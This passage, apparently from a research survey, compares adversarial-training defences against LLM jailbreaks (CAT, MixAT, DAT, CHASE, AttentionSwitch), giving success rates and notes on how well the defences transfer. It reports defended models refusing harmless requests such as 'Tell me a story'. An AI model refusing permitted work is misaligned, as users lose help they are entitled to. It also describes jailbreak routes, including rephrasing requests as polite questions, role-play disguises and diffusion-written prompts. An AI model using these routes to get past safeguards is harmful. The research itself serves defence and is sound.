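Each model trained on a single kind of text attack resisted that kind well and others poorly, like image models trained on one norm. Robustness from CAT carried over to optimised additions and human-written attacks but much less to paraphrases. MixAT did far better overall and resisted some attacks that were not in its training. Each figure is based on 40 requests, so a single request shifts it by 2.5 points and small differences mean little.

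Papers can also rank the same defences in opposite orders. For one attack that repeatedly rewrites requests, Xhonneux and colleagues report success rates on Zephyr-7B of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of evaluation problem, and it makes any ranking of these defences doubtful.

Several earlier defences failed badly against new attacks in the 2026 studies. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested natural-sounding prompts written by a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in gaps. These prompts succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, 94% with latent training and 77% with MixAT with optimised additions. No other attack they tested succeeded on more than 15% of requests against any of the three.

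Hu and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to the training data. Perturbations cover inputs close to each training request, but a few hundred requests cover little of what people might write, so a simple rewording can fall outside the covered area. They cite Schmidt and colleagues, who found that robust learning can need much more data. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to write many versions of each harmful request, keeps the most effective ones and applies embedding perturbations to them. Raising the number of versions per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of attacks written by a diffusion model from 54% to 22%.

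In the main comparison, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests with DAT, far fewer than with the other defences. But the attack that defeated the other defences generates prompts by the same diffusion-based method used for DAT's training, so DAT had already been trained against that type of attack, though not on the test requests. A version trained on the diffusion-written prompts without embedding perturbations generalised poorly to a different attack. The diffusion-based attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but one based on random variations succeeded on 88%.

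Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of transfer in *CHASE*. They trained one language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreak. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the rewrites that had worked, and tested it on five families of attack that neither model had trained on.

They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with zero for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful content. The average score fell by 43.2%, but by only 20 to 28% for an attack that adapts to the model's refusals. On one of the two test sets, the score for translated requests rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.115. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise to the five attacks, which suggests that variety in the training attacks matters.

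One recent defence transfers much better on average. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which of a model's attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) to strengthen or weaken. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when training also included two families of jailbreak. If the model can already recognise harmful requests in many forms, a defence may not need examples of each form. These rates are averages over attacks, though, so they don't measure how many requests get through under at least one attack. For CAT, that figure was 70%, even though optimised additions and human-written attacks succeeded only 5% of the time.

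### Needless refusals

Adversarial training can make language models refuse harmless requests, much as it lowers image models' accuracy on clean inputs. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests partly because of their style. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they phrased the same request as a polite question. Rephrasing harmful requests this way also got it to answer them. This is probably because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands. *MixAT* reports that R2D2 answered only 30% of harmless requests written as commands.

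Standard benchmarks can miss extra refusals of harmless requests. With DAT, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed (from 63.8% to 63.9%), but its XSTest score fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. The term that protects usefulness covers only requests like the ordinary conversations in its data, which rarely include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Widely used knowledge tests also tend to omit the chat format used in conversation, and the extra refusals may appear only in that format.

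Even the undefended model's score is uncertain. *MixAT* reports an XSTest score of 98.0% for undefended Llama-3-8B, 32 points higher than Hu and colleagues report. But embedding training clearly lowers the score in both papers.

The model in *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but these came from the same collection as its harmless training examples. On XSTest it refused more than before, mainly when requests involved fiction or role-play, which its training attacks had often used as a disguise. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. *AttentionSwitch* refused about 10% of harmless requests in its over-refusal test, whichever attacks it had trained on.
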